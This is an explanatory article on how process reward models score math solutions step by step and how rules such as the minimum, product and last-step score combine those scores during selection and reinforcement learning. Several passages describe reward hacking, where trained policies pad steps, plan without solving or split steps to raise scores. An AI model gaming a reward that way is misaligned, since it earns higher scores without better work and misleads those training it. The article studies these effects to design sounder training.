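# Combining step-level rewards from process reward models when the policy changes

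## What a process reward model scores, and where scores are combined

A language model usually writes out its solution to a mathematics problem step by step, ending with an answer. Developers improve such models by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many solutions, a scoring rule gives each one a number, and an algorithm adjusts the model to write high-scoring text more often. Researchers call the model being trained the *policy* and treat it as a probability distribution over texts. A *process reward model* (PRM) is a separate model that takes a problem and a partly written solution and scores the latest step.

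A process reward model gives a twenty-step solution twenty scores. To compare two solutions or train on them, we need a rule that combines each solution's scores into one. Different rules can rank the same solutions differently, and a rule that suits the policy at the start of training may not suit it later.

### Steps, outcomes and labels

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a solution divided into steps. The problem is to find the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator. The solution calls the numerator x, writes the denominator as 3x − 7, sets x/(3x − 7) equal to 2/5, and multiplies out to get 5x = 6x − 14. Each line is one step. The OpenAI team had fine-tuned its model to put every step on its own line, but this is only a convention. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning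 with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey, lists systems that score every token (a word or piece of a word) and others that merge neighbouring steps. The choice of unit matters because some combining rules depend heavily on the number of steps.

The simpler alternative is an *outcome reward*, one score for the whole solution, usually 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if not. It is called a *verifiable reward* if a program computes it by checking the final answer against a known one. When no known answer is available, an outcome reward model can estimate the reward. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines an outcome reward model as p = ORM(q, x), where p is the probability that the final answer in solution x to question q is right. It defines a process reward model as p_t = PRM([q, x_1 … x_{t−1}], x_t), where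 p_t is the probability that step t is correct given the question and all earlier steps.

An outcome reward of 0 on a twenty-step solution doesn't show which step was wrong, and a solution that reaches the right answer through bad working can still get a reward of 1. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), an early comparison, concluded that outcome feedback needs fewer labels and is good enough when only the final answer matters, but that process feedback is worth having when the working must be right. Lightman and colleagues then used harder problems and far more step labels, and found that the process reward model was also better at picking out right answers.

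A process reward model learns from steps whose labels come from people, sampled completions, or another language model acting as a judge.

Lightman and colleagues had people label each step as positive, negative or neutral. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The training labels for each solution stop at its first mistake, so they provide no basis for scoring the steps after it.

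Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, did away with the labellers. They defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the right answer, which a computer can estimate. The method cuts a solution off after some step and gives the fragment to a language model, the "completer", which writes N different *completions*, each a continuation to a final answer. A program compares the N answers with the known one. From that comparison the step can get either of two labels:

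- The *hard label* is 1 if at least one completion reaches the right answer, and 0 if none does.
- The *soft label* is the share of completions that reach it, an estimate of the *success rate* from that point.

The same procedure runs at every step of every solution. Wang and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter completer with N = 8 on roughly 170,000 solutions to grade-school problems from the GSM8K dataset and 270,000 to competition problems from the MATH dataset. In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) point out that ten steps with eight completions each require eighty generated texts for one problem, and they put the computation at 38.8 times that needed to train an outcome reward model.

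A step gets the hard label 1 if at least one of N completions from it succeeds, so hard labels are lenient, and more so as N grows. If each completion from a step succeeds one time in ten, the step gets the label 1 with probability 1 − 0.9^N, which is 34% when N is 4 and 57% when N is 8. Wang and colleagues saw this effect when they compared automatic labels with their own hand labels for 160 steps from grade-school problems. With a 70-billion-parameter completer, hard labels agreed with the hand labels 86% of the time at N = 4, and agreement fell as N grew further. Soft labels moved closer to the hand labels with more completions. Reward models trained on either kind selected solutions about equally well, and the team kept hard labels for convenience.

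Judge models are the newest of these sources and the easiest to use outside mathematics. In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model read solutions to college-level questions in fourteen subjects and find the earliest bad step. They labeled every step before it 1 and the bad step −1, and discarded the later steps. A manual check of a small sample agreed with the judge on 83% of the solutions it had passed as correct and 70% of those it had faulted. These figures depend a good deal on the judge's setup. Without definitions of good and bad steps and without the reference answer, agreement on the solutions it had first passed as correct fell from 83% to 7%. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) combines two sources, sampled completions and a judge.

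Labels from these sources measure different things. Liu and colleagues distinguish labels of *correctness*, which record whether a step is right in itself, from labels of *value*, which record how likely the step is to lead to a correct answer. A step that restates the problem is correct but makes no progress toward an answer, while a step with a mistake can still have a decent success rate if the completer tends to correct it. Yuan and colleagues add a third option, the change in expected success from one step to the next. A reader can't tell from a score of 0.7 alone which of these it represents.

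### Two places where numbers are combined

Math-Shepherd's procedure combines numbers twice. It first turns the outcomes of eight completions into one label for a step, which is *combining over completions*. Later, the trained reward model scores every step of a new solution, and the procedure turns those scores into one number for the solution, which is *combining over steps*. Papers tend to call both "aggregation", which causes confusion because the natural formulas look alike. Yuan and colleagues write the hard label as the maximum over completions and the soft label as their mean (they also derive an exponential average that lies between the two). The same paper then scores a whole solution by its lowest step, which is consistent with using a maximum for the hard label because the minimum is taken over steps rather than completions.

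How completions are combined into a step's label limits what a rule over steps can do afterwards. Suppose a solution has four steps, with eight completions from each, of which 6, 5, 1 and 4 succeed. The soft labels are 0.75, 0.625, 0.125 and 0.5, and a minimum over steps picks out the third step. The hard labels are all 1, so no rule over steps can tell from them that the third step had the fewest successes.

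A reward model softens this somewhat because it returns a probability instead of a 0 or 1, but what that probability means depends on the training labels. A model trained on hard labels with N = 8 estimates the chance that at least one of eight completions succeeds. A score of 0.9 then corresponds to a success rate of only about 25% for a single completion, because 1 − 0.75^8 is about 0.9. If the model were trained on soft labels, the same score would mean a 90% success rate for a single completion.

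### Six rules over steps, and three solutions

Write r_1 to r_T for the scores of a solution's T steps. Six rules come up again and again:

- The minimum is the lowest score.
- The product multiplies all the scores together.
- The mean is their sum divided by T.
- The last-step rule keeps r_T and ignores the rest.
- The maximum is the highest score.
- The sum adds them up.

Some rules for combining step scores have a clear rationale. Lightman and colleagues multiply the scores to get the probability that every step is correct. The usual argument for the minimum is that one bad step invalidates a solution. The last step's score can stand for the whole solution because the reward model has the whole solution as input by then. Nobody seems to argue for the maximum, which the documentation of Scorio, a software library that implements these rules, describes as "included for completeness".

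Suppose there are three solutions to the same problem. Solution A has four steps, scored 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9. Solution B has four steps, each scored 0.7. Solution C has twenty steps, each scored 0.93.

| Rule | A | B | C | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.93 | C, B, A |
| Product | 0.219 | 0.240 | 0.234 | B, C, A |
| Mean | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.93 | C, A, B |
| Last | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.93 | C, A, B |
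| Maximum | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.93 | C, A, B |
| Sum | 3.0 | 2.8 | 18.6 | C, A, B |

Much of the disagreement between the rules is about A, whose third step is doubtful. The minimum and the product rank A last because of that step, while the other rules either ignore it or let the three good steps make up for it. Every step of C scores higher than every step of B, but the product still ranks B above C, because multiplying twenty scores slightly below 1 gives a small number. If C had set out the same working in ten steps of 0.93, its product would have been 0.484 and it would easily have ranked first. The sum instead favors solutions with more steps. C's sum of 18.6 mostly reflects its number of steps, and twenty steps of 0.2 would still have beaten A and B.

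*StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) measures how much the product's sensitivity to length affects which solution is selected. It compares the product with the geometric mean, the T-th root of the product, which removes most of the length effect. For each problem, Zheng deleted one step from one of 32 solutions, replaced another candidate in the pool with the shortened version, and checked whether the selected solution changed. It changed more often under the product in all fourteen pairings of a reward model with a problem set, by 9.6 percentage points on average. The gap was small for the Qwen reward model, the most modern of the seven, with 12 changes under the product and 7 under the geometric mean on 397 grade-school problems, and 17 and 11 on 302 competition problems. This is a single author's reanalysis of stored records, so the direction of the difference is more trustworthy than its size.

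### How the numbers enter selection and training

The simplest use of a combined score is *best-of-N*, which samples N solutions, scores each, and keeps the highest-scoring one. N here is the number of whole solutions, not the number of completions from one fragment, as in Math-Shepherd's labels. Lightman and colleagues evaluated their reward model with 1,860 solutions per problem and got 78.2% of problems right with the product and 77.6% with the minimum. They considered the difference minor but noted that the product is slightly biased against longer solutions.

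Later comparisons mostly agree. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) tested all six rules on 23 problem sets, choosing among eight solutions from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The last-step rule averaged 72.7%, the minimum 72.2%, the mean 72.1% and the product 72.0%, differences well within the noise. The maximum (68.8%) and the sum (67.6%) were clearly worse, and both scored below a plain majority vote among the eight answers (71.4%). *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) also reports that the maximum did poorly and that the mean and the minimum did well. The mean was slightly ahead, but the paper adopts the minimum because it fits the logic of proof. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) says several studies have found that the effect of the rule depends on the reward model, and in its own comparison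 the last step and the product performed almost equally.

For best-of-N accuracy on school and competition mathematics, with models of this size, the choice of rule makes little difference as long as one avoids the maximum and the sum. But rules with similar accuracy can still disagree about which reasoning is better. Zheng found that with the Qwen reward model, the product and the geometric mean chose different solutions on 121 of 500 grade-school problems and 216 of 500 competition problems. Their accuracy was nonetheless identical on the first set (447 right answers each) and nearly so on the second (372 against 369), largely because both chosen solutions often ended in the right answer.

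In Math-Shepherd, Wang and colleagues took the minimum of the step scores to select solutions, but used the same scores as step rewards in reinforcement learning. They trained their policies with a step-by-step form of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm, and gave a reward at the end of every step instead of a single one at the end of the solution. The algorithm credits each step with a *return*, normally the sum of the rewards from that step on. Reinforcement learning therefore sums rewards over steps by default, although the sum did worst in best-of-N, and a designer who wants a minimum or any other rule has to build it in.

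That training worked, at least on the models of 2023. It raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH, while PPO with an outcome reward model reached 81.8% and 31.3%. Summing step rewards therefore does not by itself make training fail, but these figures don't show how much further the policy could have been trained before it learned to exploit the sum.

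### Distribution shift

A reward model learns from fixed data, but the policy keeps changing. *Distribution shift* is the difference between the texts and policy behind the reward model's training data and the texts and policy it is later used on. It comes in two forms, and much of the disagreement over combining rules depends on which form is meant.

When the policy changes, the reward model may have to score unfamiliar text. Cinquin and colleagues found that the Qwen reward model's scores tracked correctness better on GSM8K and MATH, the problem sets it was trained on, than on the other sets they tested. The effect is stronger outside mathematics. Zeng and colleagues used the scores of a Qwen mathematics reward model to weight a vote among sixteen answers. This improved on an unweighted vote by 4.8 percentage points on mathematics questions but only 0.2 on history questions. A policy in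 training can cause similar trouble within mathematics, because it may start to write longer solutions or adopt a style that was rare in the reward model's data.

The other form can arise even on familiar text. A label made from completions records how often the completer could succeed from that point. Suppose 2 of 8 completions from a half-finished solution succeeded, giving a soft label of 0.25, but after thousands of updates the policy under training finishes the same fragment correctly 6 times in 8. The reward model still returns 0.25, which is accurate for the completer but too low for the current policy, whose success rate is 0.75. Correctness labels largely avoid this problem, because whether 5x = 6x − 14 follows from the line above does not depend on which model writes the next line.

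Wang and colleagues found that label quality depends on the completer. Larger completers produced labels closer to human judgement, and a completer whose training data omitted the questions being labelled produced much worse ones. On MATH, their automatic labels also outperformed PRM800K. They attribute this partly to the difference between the GPT-4 text in PRM800K and the Llama-based solutions being tested, but their dataset was also four times as large, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of that difference.

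*On-policy reward modelling* means training the reward model on texts from the policy now being trained. *Off-policy reward modelling* uses texts from another policy, or from an earlier version of the same one. A dataset can be on-policy in its solutions and off-policy in its completions, or the reverse. Math-Shepherd was off-policy in both. Its solutions came from purpose-trained models of 7 and 13 billion parameters and its completions came from LLemma-7B, while the policies being trained were LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B.

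Before PPO, picking the best of 256 solutions from Mistral-7B by Math-Shepherd score solved 37.3% of a 500-problem sample of MATH, compared with 35.1% for a majority vote. After PPO, the majority vote did better, solving 42.3% compared with 41.1% for the reward model. On GSM8K, the reward model kept a one-point lead. Wang and colleagues suspected that the initial reward model was no longer good enough to supervise the stronger policy. They may well be right, but unfamiliar text and outdated success rates would both produce this pattern, and the experiment cannot distinguish between them.

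### Why the combined number matters more in training

Best-of-N depends only on the order of the combined scores, but training also depends on their size. Developers usually penalise the policy for departing from the *initial policy* π0, which is the policy before reinforcement learning. The policy that best trades reward against this penalty is the *regularised optimum* π*, which is proportional to π0 × exp(η × reward). The parameter η is the weight of reward relative to the penalty, so a larger η permits a larger departure from π0. Wang and colleagues set the penalty's coefficient to 0.04, which corresponds to η = 25.

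Suppose the initial policy produces solutions A, B and C equally often, the reward is the combined score of the whole solution, and η is a gentler 10. If the scores are combined by taking the minimum, the optimal policy produces C 91% of the time, B 9%, and A almost never. With the product, the shares of A, B and C are 34%, 36% and 29%, close to the initial equal shares. The mean gives C 79%, A 13% and B 8%, and the sum gives C almost exactly 100%. The step scores and the reward model are the same in all four cases, so these differences come only from the rule for combining scores.

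Training also amplifies errors in the scores. If C's scores are high because its steps are sound, the shift towards C is intended. If they are high because the reward model overrates a certain kind of safe, padded step, training produces more padded steps, and the result is *reward hacking*, a higher score without better work. *VeriGate* (2026) describes this as a general hazard for policies optimised directly on process reward models. Liu and colleagues conclude that these models have a fairly solid advantage over outcome rewards for selecting solutions, but a less clear one in reinforcement learning. The combination rule also affects how the policy shifts, since training on the sum favours long solutions and training on the product favours short ones. Either shift leads the policy to produce text of a kind that was less common in the reward model's training data.

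## Taking the weakest step as the value of a solution

Lightman and colleagues print a model's solution to a problem that asks for the average test score of 30 students, of whom twenty scored 80, eight scored 90 and two scored 100. The model correctly writes the total as 80 × 20 + 90 × 8 + 100 × 2, but in the seventh step it rewrites this as 80 × (20 + 1) + 90 × 8 + 100, which is 20 too low. The remaining steps do correct arithmetic on the wrong expression, so the solution ends with 83.33 instead of 84. A mean over steps could still give this solution a high score, because nearly every step is sound.

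A solution can be judged by its weakest step because each line of a derivation relies on the lines above it. A false line leaves the lines that follow unsupported, and correct lines elsewhere can't fix that. The solution's value is therefore the minimum of its step scores. If the scores are probabilities and errors are independent, the same reasoning leads to the product of the scores, which is the probability that every step is correct. Both rules assume that a score measures whether a step is correct, which is true of only some labels.

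### The evidence from choosing among solutions

Later work usually traces the idea of scoring a solution by its weakest step to Lightman and colleagues. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) cites them as a precedent for using the minimum. But Lightman and colleagues used the product of the step scores for their main results and tried the minimum only as a variant.

Their experiment involved no reinforcement learning. One fixed model, fine-tuned from GPT-4, generated every solution, and the team measured how often each reward model selected a correct one. After each step, the process reward model predicts the step's label as a single token, and the step's score is the probability of a good label. To make the labels informative, the team mostly gave labellers solutions that the current process reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because the model must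 have scored at least one step wrongly in each. Labelling took place in ten rounds, and the team retrained the model between rounds. They trained the outcome reward model on a separate, much larger set of 100 solutions per problem, sampled without this selection.

On 500 held-out MATH problems, Lightman and colleagues got 78.2% right using the product of the step scores, compared with 72.4% using the outcome reward model and 69.6% using a majority vote. The process reward model's lead grew as the number of solutions rose. It also led on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams. Choosing from 100 solutions to each question, the product was correct 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome model and 61.3% for the vote.

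This was good evidence that step labels help, at least for the models of 2023. The two reward models had different training data, but a smaller experiment removed that difference. Lightman and colleagues trained smaller reward models on identical sets of solutions, labelled by their large process reward model, and step labels gave better results than outcome labels at every dataset size.

The paper's main comparison was between kinds of reward model, so these results don't show that the product or the minimum is the right rule. Its only direct test of rules compared the product and the minimum, counting neutral steps first as good and then as bad. The product led by 391 problems to 388 when neutral steps counted as good, but the minimum led by 389 to 387 when they counted as bad. All four results are within four problems of each other, and the test did not include the mean or the last step.

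### A minimum as the training objective

Cheng and colleagues start from the mismatch already seen in Math-Shepherd, where selection uses the minimum of the step scores but training uses their sum. Their algorithm, PURE, uses the minimum in training too. Its objective is the expected value of min(r_1, …, r_n) over problems and sampled solutions, where r_1, …, r_n are the scores of a solution's n steps.

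To train on this objective, the algorithm needs a return for every step. The step with the lowest score gets that score as its return. Every earlier step gets the same return, because the policy wrote the worst step in response to those steps. Every later step gets 0 because it leaves the minimum unchanged.

PURE achieves this by changing the scores and leaving the rest of the training code alone:

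1. The policy writes eight solutions to a problem, and the reward model scores every step.
2. The algorithm replaces each score r_i with r_i × exp(−r_i/T) / Σ_j exp(−r_j/T). T is a temperature here, and the sum in the denominator runs over all steps of the solution. Lower scores get exponentially larger weights, and the weights add up to 1.
3. Each reweighted score goes on the last token of its step, and all other tokens get 0.
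4. The training code sums rewards from each step on, as it always does, and subtracts a baseline computed from the other seven solutions.

As T approaches 0, the worst step's weight approaches 1 and the other weights approach 0. In the limit, the reweighted scores are zero at every step except the worst, so summing them gives exactly the returns described above. Cheng and colleagues trained with T = 0.1.

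Take a solution with four steps scored 0.8, 0.6, −0.7 and 0.5, where a negative score marks a step that the reward model considers wrong. With no discounting and before subtracting any baseline, the returns are:

| Step | Score | Summation | PURE, T = 0.1 | PURE, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.2 | −0.70 | −0.12 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.70 | −0.21 |
| 3 | −0.7 | −0.2 | −0.70 | −0.31 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.08 |

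Under summation, the first step has the highest return of the four even though the solution goes wrong two steps later. Cheng and colleagues show the same effect in a nine-step solution from their training, with three planning steps followed by six working steps, some of them wrong. Summation makes the planning steps more likely and the wrong working steps less likely, so the policy can gain reward by planning and never solving. Taking the minimum makes all nine steps less likely and reduces the probability of the first wrong step the most.

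They also argue that if step scores lie between −1 and 1, taking the minimum keeps the return in that range however long the solution is. Under summation, the return of a twenty-step solution can be anywhere from −20 to 20, and a policy can raise it by adding steps. They report that training lasted longer with the minimum, although the policy still ended up exploiting the reward model when it had no other reward.

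In a blog post on the same method, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) explain that they did not use the product of the step scores because it shrinks towards 0 when a solution has many steps and fails when scores are negative. If two wrong steps each score −0.7, their product is 0.49, so the second mistake would cancel the first.

PURE's returns identify the faulty step less precisely than the step scores they are computed from. In the example, steps 1 and 2 look sound but get a return of −0.7, the same as the false step. The policy can learn to keep a good opening if that opening also appears in solutions whose worst step scores higher, but this requires enough samples to include both kinds of solution.

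A subtler problem is that a poor step can get a higher return than a good one, because every step after the worst gets a return of 0. Suppose the first of two steps scores 0.6. If the second scores 0.9, its return is 0. If it scores 0.3 instead, it is the worst step and its return is 0.3, which is higher although the solution's minimum has dropped from 0.6 to 0.3. Setting T to 0.1 changes these returns only slightly, to 0.04 and 0.29. PURE's baseline doesn't help, because it is the same for every step of a solution. The order is correct when the poor step's score is negative, because its return is then below 0. PURE therefore needs a reward model that gives bad steps negative scores, as Cheng and colleagues' model does in their example. With scores between 0 and 1, the rule would push the policy to put its weakest step late.

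### Two formulas called soft-min

PURE sums the step scores with exponentially larger weights on lower scores, which pulls the total towards the lowest score. This is *soft-min weighting over steps*. "Soft-min" is also the name of another formula, −T × ln of the mean of exp(−r/T). When the rewards r come from many completions of one partial solution, that formula gives the *soft-min over completions*, usually written with η in place of 1/T, as −(1/η) ln of the mean of exp(−η × reward). Both formulas approach the minimum as T approaches 0 and the mean as T grows large, but they behave differently at temperatures in between.

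If two steps are scored 0.2 and 0.5 and T = 0.1, their weights are about 0.953 and 0.047, and the weighted sum is 0.214. If the second step's score rises to 0.7, its weight drops to 0.007 and the weighted sum falls to 0.203, so the better solution gets the lower score. With the logarithmic formula, the value rises from 0.264 to 0.269, as it should.

This happens because a better score adds to the weighted sum but also reduces the step's weight and shifts that weight to the weaker steps. Write S for the weighted sum and w_k for the weight of step k. A small increase in r_k changes S at the rate w_k × (1 − (r_k − S)/T), which is negative whenever r_k is more than T above S. In the logarithmic formula, the rate is just w_k, which is never negative.

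With two steps the loss is only about 0.01, but it grows with the number of steps. Suppose a twenty-step solution has one step at 0.2 and nineteen at 0.5. At T = 0.1, the weighted sum is 0.346, well above the minimum of 0.2, because the nineteen small weights add up to almost half of the total. If all nineteen steps improve to 0.9, the weighted sum falls to 0.212, so a policy trained on it would lose reward for improving most of its solution. A much smaller T would reduce the loss, but it would also put almost all the weight on one step, so a single error by the reward model would have a larger effect on the result.

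The logarithmic formula is also affected by solution length. It can exceed the true minimum by up to T × ln n, which is 0.30 for twenty steps at T = 0.1. Without the division by n, the formula never exceeds the minimum but can fall below it by the same amount, so it tends to lower the values of long solutions instead of raising them.

Cheng and colleagues also used the weighted sum to select among 1,024 solutions per problem from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Their reward model reached 91.6% on GSM8K and 62.6% on MATH, compared with 89.7% and 57.4% for a majority vote. The weighted sum is therefore usable for selection at T = 0.1 despite its odd behaviour, but these results include no comparison with other rules applied to the same scores.

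### A value function for a minimum

Many reinforcement learning algorithms, including the usual form of PPO, train a second model called a *value function* to predict the return from a given point onwards. The standard way of training it relies on the return being a sum of rewards, so that the value of the current position is the next reward plus the value of the next position (the Bellman equation). It isn't obvious that this method can work when the return is the minimum of the step rewards instead.

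Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *Recursive Reward Aggregation* that any rule that can process rewards one at a time, with a fixed amount of memory, has a Bellman equation. The rule needs a starting value and an update. The sum starts at 0 and adds each new reward, while the minimum starts at infinity and keeps the lower of the new reward and the value so far. For the minimum, the value of a position s satisfies V(s) = min(r, V(s′)), where r is the next reward and s′ is the next position.

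We work backwards through the four scores above. The value before step 4 is 0.5. Before step 3 it is the lower of −0.7 and 0.5, which is −0.7, and it stays at −0.7 before steps 2 and 1. PURE gives the same numbers except at the last step, where its return is 0. The recursion gives 0.5 at that step because it takes the lowest of only the rewards still to come.

Some rules need more than one running quantity. Tang and colleagues compute a mean by keeping a sum and a count and dividing at the end. Soft-min weighting can be computed the same way, with running totals of exp(−r/T) and r × exp(−r/T). The logarithmic formula without the division by n needs only one quantity, because their framework includes log-sum-exp.

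When a policy is random, the expected minimum can differ from the minimum of the expected scores. Suppose a policy writes two steps that score 0.9 and 0.1 half the time and 0.1 and 0.9 the other half. The expected minimum is 0.1, but each step has an expected score of 0.5, so the minimum of the expected scores is 0.5. With a sum, the order of operations doesn't matter, and the result is 1.0 either way. Tang and colleagues point out that an early method for maximising the highest reward made the same mistake with the maximum, and so optimised the wrong quantity. PURE avoids the mistake when it scores complete sampled solutions, because it combines the steps within each solution before averaging across solutions. A value function that learns by comparing one reward with the *average* value of the next position would make it too. Tang and colleagues address this by tracking the whole distribution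 of the future minimum, but they leave a full study of how well such methods converge for later.

The best continuation also depends on the scores of earlier steps. Suppose a solution already contains a step scored 0.3, and the policy can continue in two ways. A safe continuation has a lowest score of 0.5. A risky one has a lowest score of 0.9 half the time and 0.2 the other half. Ignoring the earlier step, the risky continuation is better, with an expected minimum of 0.55. But the earlier 0.3 caps the value of the whole solution, so the safe continuation yields 0.3 and the risky one averages 0.25. The algorithm therefore has to take the lowest score so far into account. This isn't necessary when rewards are summed, because past rewards add the same constant to every continuation. For language models it is at least feasible, since the text so far determines the scores of the steps in it.

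One way to do this is to reward each step by how much it changes the running minimum. In the four-step example, the running minimum goes 0.8, 0.6, −0.7, −0.7, so the step rewards are 0.8, −0.2, −1.3 and 0. They add up to −0.7, the minimum of the whole solution, and ordinary summation gives returns of −0.7, −1.5, −1.3 and 0. Each return is the final minimum less the minimum before the step, so lowering the minimum can't increase a step's return. This also corrects the two-step case that PURE gets the wrong way round, giving a second step of 0.9 a reward of 0 and one of 0.3 a reward of −0.3. Tang and colleagues compare their method with an earlier one that also builds step rewards from consecutive differences, but in a financial measure rather than a minimum.

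Discounting multiplies later rewards by a factor γ below 1 for each step of delay. This gives later rewards less weight in a sum, but it makes good late steps look bad when the return is a minimum. With γ = 0.99, twenty steps that each score 0.93 have a discounted minimum of 0.77, because the last score shrinks to 0.93 × 0.99^19. Discounting also moves negative scores closer to zero, so late mistakes look milder. The return rule in PURE assumes γ = 1, which avoids both effects.

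Tang and colleagues tested their framework on simulated control tasks and a share portfolio, not on language models. In a spacecraft-landing task, an agent trained on the minimum reward descended cautiously and avoided sudden changes of thrust. A designer would want a policy to be cautious when writing a proof, but a policy can also be cautious by writing little that could be marked wrong.

### Misjudged steps, length and independence

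The minimum depends on one score, so it is only as good as that score. Solution A has step scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9. Suppose its third step is wrong, but the reward model overrates it at 0.9 instead of 0.3. The minimum then rises from 0.30 to 0.90 and the product from 0.22 to 0.66, while the mean rises only from 0.75 to 0.90. Lightman and colleagues show an error of this kind in a probability problem, where the solution counts five ways for two people to exchange balls of the same colour when there are ten. Their reward model missed the mistake, so the minimum gives no sign that the solution is wrong.

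The opposite error, a low score for a sound step, is more likely to occur somewhere in a longer solution. If a reward model wrongly gives a low score to 2% of sound steps, independently of one another, then the probability that a correct solution contains no such error is 92% for four steps, 67% for twenty and 36% for fifty. Lightman and colleagues mention a bias against long solutions only for the product, but the minimum of noisy scores has one too. The minimum's bias comes from errors in the scores, so it would disappear with a perfect reward model.

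Splitting a step into smaller ones also affects the minimum and the product differently. If a step that is right with probability 0.81 is split into two lines, each right with probability 0.9 given what came before, the product is still 0.81 but the minimum rises to 0.9. A policy trained on the minimum can therefore increase its reward by splitting the same reasoning into smaller steps, even when every score is accurate. Splitting doesn't change the product when the scores are accurate, but if the reward model gives every line about the same score however little it contains, the product falls with each split.

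Neither rule rewards progress. In Lightman and colleagues' instructions, a neutral step is correct and reasonable but doesn't advance the solution, and their preferred scoring counts it as good. A solution can add any number of such steps without lowering its minimum, as long as the reward model is confident about them. In an early phase of the labelling, people rated several candidate steps at each point, and the solution continued from a random positive one, or from a neutral one if none was positive. These solutions often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps.

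Multiplying the step probabilities also assumes that errors are independent. An exercise in *Checking reasoning steps*, part of a tutorial by the research organisation Ought, multiplies four step probabilities, 0.76, 0.57, 0.51 and 0.83, and gets 0.18 for the whole argument. Without that assumption, the chance that every step is right could be anything from 0 to 0.51. The upper limit is the probability of the weakest step, so taking the minimum gives the most optimistic estimate consistent with the scores. It is correct if the other steps are always right whenever the weakest one is.

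Multiplying the step scores is valid if each score is the probability that a step is right *given that all earlier steps are right*, even if errors are not independent. The labels in PRM800K come close to meeting this condition because they stop at the first mistake, so the reward model is trained on steps whose earlier steps are all correct. A gap remains because the reward model scores each step from the text up to that point, so the score doesn't change if a later line exposes a mistake in that step.

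The reward model's errors are rarely independent. Suppose the policy adopts an unfamiliar notation during training, and this lowers the score of every sound step from 0.97 to 0.90. Over twenty steps, the product falls from 0.54 to 0.12 because it includes the lower score twenty times, while the minimum falls only from 0.97 to 0.90. If the new notation instead lowers the score of a single step to 0.10 and the others stay at 0.97, the minimum falls to 0.10 and the product to 0.06, and both rules reject a sound solution. The minimum is therefore safer when drift lowers all scores slightly, but it offers almost no protection when drift produces a few large errors.

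## Choosing the rule by how the step labels were made

The minimum and the product suit scores that measure correctness. Labels made from completions measure future success instead, so scores learned from them may need a different rule.

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, which Alibaba's Qwen team published in January 2025, bases its advice about how to combine step scores on this difference. It calls a model that judges whether the current step is correct a "reward model" and one that predicts eventual success a "value model". By that definition, training a process reward model on completion-based labels produces something close to a value model. The team recommends taking the product or minimum of the scores when they measure correctness, and using the last step's score when they predict eventual success.

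### Correctness scores and future-success scores

The two kinds of score differ on solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step. ProcessBench, a collection of solutions in which people have marked the first wrong step, contains 521 such solutions. The Qwen team fine-tuned two reward models from the same 7-billion-parameter model, one on the human labels of PRM800K and the other on the completion-based labels of Math-Shepherd. Averaged over four subsets of these solutions, the smallest of which has only seven, the first model found the wrong step in 38.2% of solutions and the second in 3.8%. The second model may still be scoring steps as it was trained to, because completions from a wrong step can often reach the right answer.

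The team also compared three sources of step labels: completions for 860,000 solutions, a judge model for the same 860,000, and people for the 264,000 solutions of PRM800K. The source made little difference when the reward models chose among eight solutions. Averaged over seven problem sets, they got 65.9% of problems right with labels from completions, 65.3% with the judge's and 64.9% with people's. On ProcessBench, where a model must find the first error or pass a sound solution, the order was reversed and the differences were large. The F1 scores, here the harmonic mean of the accuracies on flawed and on sound solutions, were 40.1 for completions, 46.5 for the judge and 56.5 for people.

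### Why the last score might be enough

Multiplying step scores makes sense when each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier steps are correct, but not when the scores are success rates. If the same policy writes the solution and the completions, the success rate after step t, V_t, is the average of V_{t+1} over all the next steps the policy might write. V_t already accounts for every mistake the policy might make later, so multiplying it by V_{t+1} counts many of them twice.

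Suppose a correct four-step solution has success rates of 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0, so half of the completions from its first step failed. The last-step rule scores the solution 1.0. The minimum scores it 0.5 and the product 0.27, because both penalise it for failures in other completions from its early steps.

Suppose a second solution to the same problem is wrong, and the reward model scores its steps 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.55. The last score should be 0, but the reward model has missed the mistake. The minimum picks the wrong solution, by 0.55 to 0.5. The last-step rule and the product both pick the correct one, the product by 0.27 to 0.18.

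This example depends on the reward model's mistake. If the success rates were perfectly accurate, the last step of a wrong solution would always score 0, making its minimum and product 0 too. Every step of a correct solution would score above 0, because at least one continuation, its own, succeeds. All three rules would then always prefer a correct solution to a wrong one. Using the last step's score leaves more room for error. On a hard problem where only one completion in twenty succeeds from the first step, a correct solution has a minimum of at most 0.05, so a small error in scoring a wrong solution can give it a higher minimum. At the last step, the accurate scores are 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, so it takes a much larger error to reverse their order.

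Hard labels weaken the argument further. With N = 8, they turn the success rates 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0 into scores of about 0.996, 0.999, 1.0 and 1.0. The product of these scores is 0.995, so the penalty for early uncertainty almost vanishes. A model trained on hard labels, like Math-Shepherd's, falls between the two categories because it gives a low score only when a step leaves almost no chance of reaching the right answer.

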